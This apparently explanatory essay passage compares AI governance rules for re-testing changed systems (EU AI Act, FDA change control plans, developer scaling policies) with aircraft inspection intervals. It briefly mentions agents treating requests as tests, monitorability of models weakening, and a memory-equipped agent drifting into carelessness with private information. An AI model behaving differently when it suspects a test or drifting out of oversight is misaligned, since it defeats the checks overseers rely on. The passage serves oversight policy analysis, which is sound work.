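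Monitoring real work reduces this problem, because an agent has less reason to treat an ordinary request as a test. But monitoring is becoming less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than expected. An operator who sets an inspection interval from today's detection rate may therefore need a shorter one for the next model. Aircraft inspectors rarely have to shorten an interval for this reason, because a method that finds a 10 mm crack this year will normally find one next year.

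### Rules for testing a changed system

The EU's AI Act addresses change most directly, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education or credit assessment. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. For many of them, the company that supplies the system carries out the assessment itself. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

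Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for changes that result from a system's continued learning after release, which the recital describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", if the provider planned and assessed those changes in advance.

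An agent's memory fits the description of automatic adaptation fairly well, since stored notes change how the agent works without anyone altering its software. But it is unclear how much a provider must specify in advance. A provider can decide what kinds of notes an agent may keep and for how long, but cannot know what the notes will say. If a general statement that the agent will store notes is enough, memory could change the agent's behaviour a great deal without triggering a new assessment. Under a stricter reading, the provider would have to set limits on the resulting behaviour and show that the agent stays within them. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the exception, which covers changes in performance only if the provider has already assessed them.

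Article 72 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Providers must follow a written plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risk. But the article sets no fixed interval for the monitoring and no minimum amount of drift that it must be able to detect.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies until 2 December 2027, rather than 2 August 2026, to bring stand-alone high-risk systems into compliance with the Act, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but neither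 is likely to have much practical effect before the new dates, because the delayed sections contain the requirements that a conformity assessment checks.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

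This is more specific than the EU exception, because the manufacturer has to commit to a test and a pass mark before making the change. It suits a model that the manufacturer retrains periodically. A memory that grows with each patient is harder to cover, because there is no separate update to test. The manufacturer could divide the growth into steps, for example by testing a copy of the memory after every thousand records and returning to the last approved copy if the new one fails.

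AI developers have also set their own triggers for new tests. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as four times the effective computing power, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second threshold because it couldn't precisely measure the effect of those improvements. Airlines also schedule corrosion inspections by the calendar, but they can use the corrosion that inspectors find to judge whether the interval is suitable.

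OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a broader set of triggers, including minor updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability, and new features or conditions of use that meant an earlier assessment no longer applied. Both companies revise these documents, so their current triggers may differ. The versions described here dealt mainly with models becoming capable enough to cause severe harm. An agent that gradually became careless with private information, without gaining new abilities, could have stayed below every threshold.

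Most of these triggers depend on a developer deciding to change something. An agent that accumulates memories can drift without such a decision, so it also needs a trigger based on time or use. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that controlling AI should depend less on tests before release and more on live data, staged release and "recurrent authorization". If permission to operate expired unless the operator produced new evidence, it would work much like an aircraft's limit of validity. The limit for an agent with memory could be set by the number of stored records as well as by date, just as an aircraft's limit can be set in both flights and hours.
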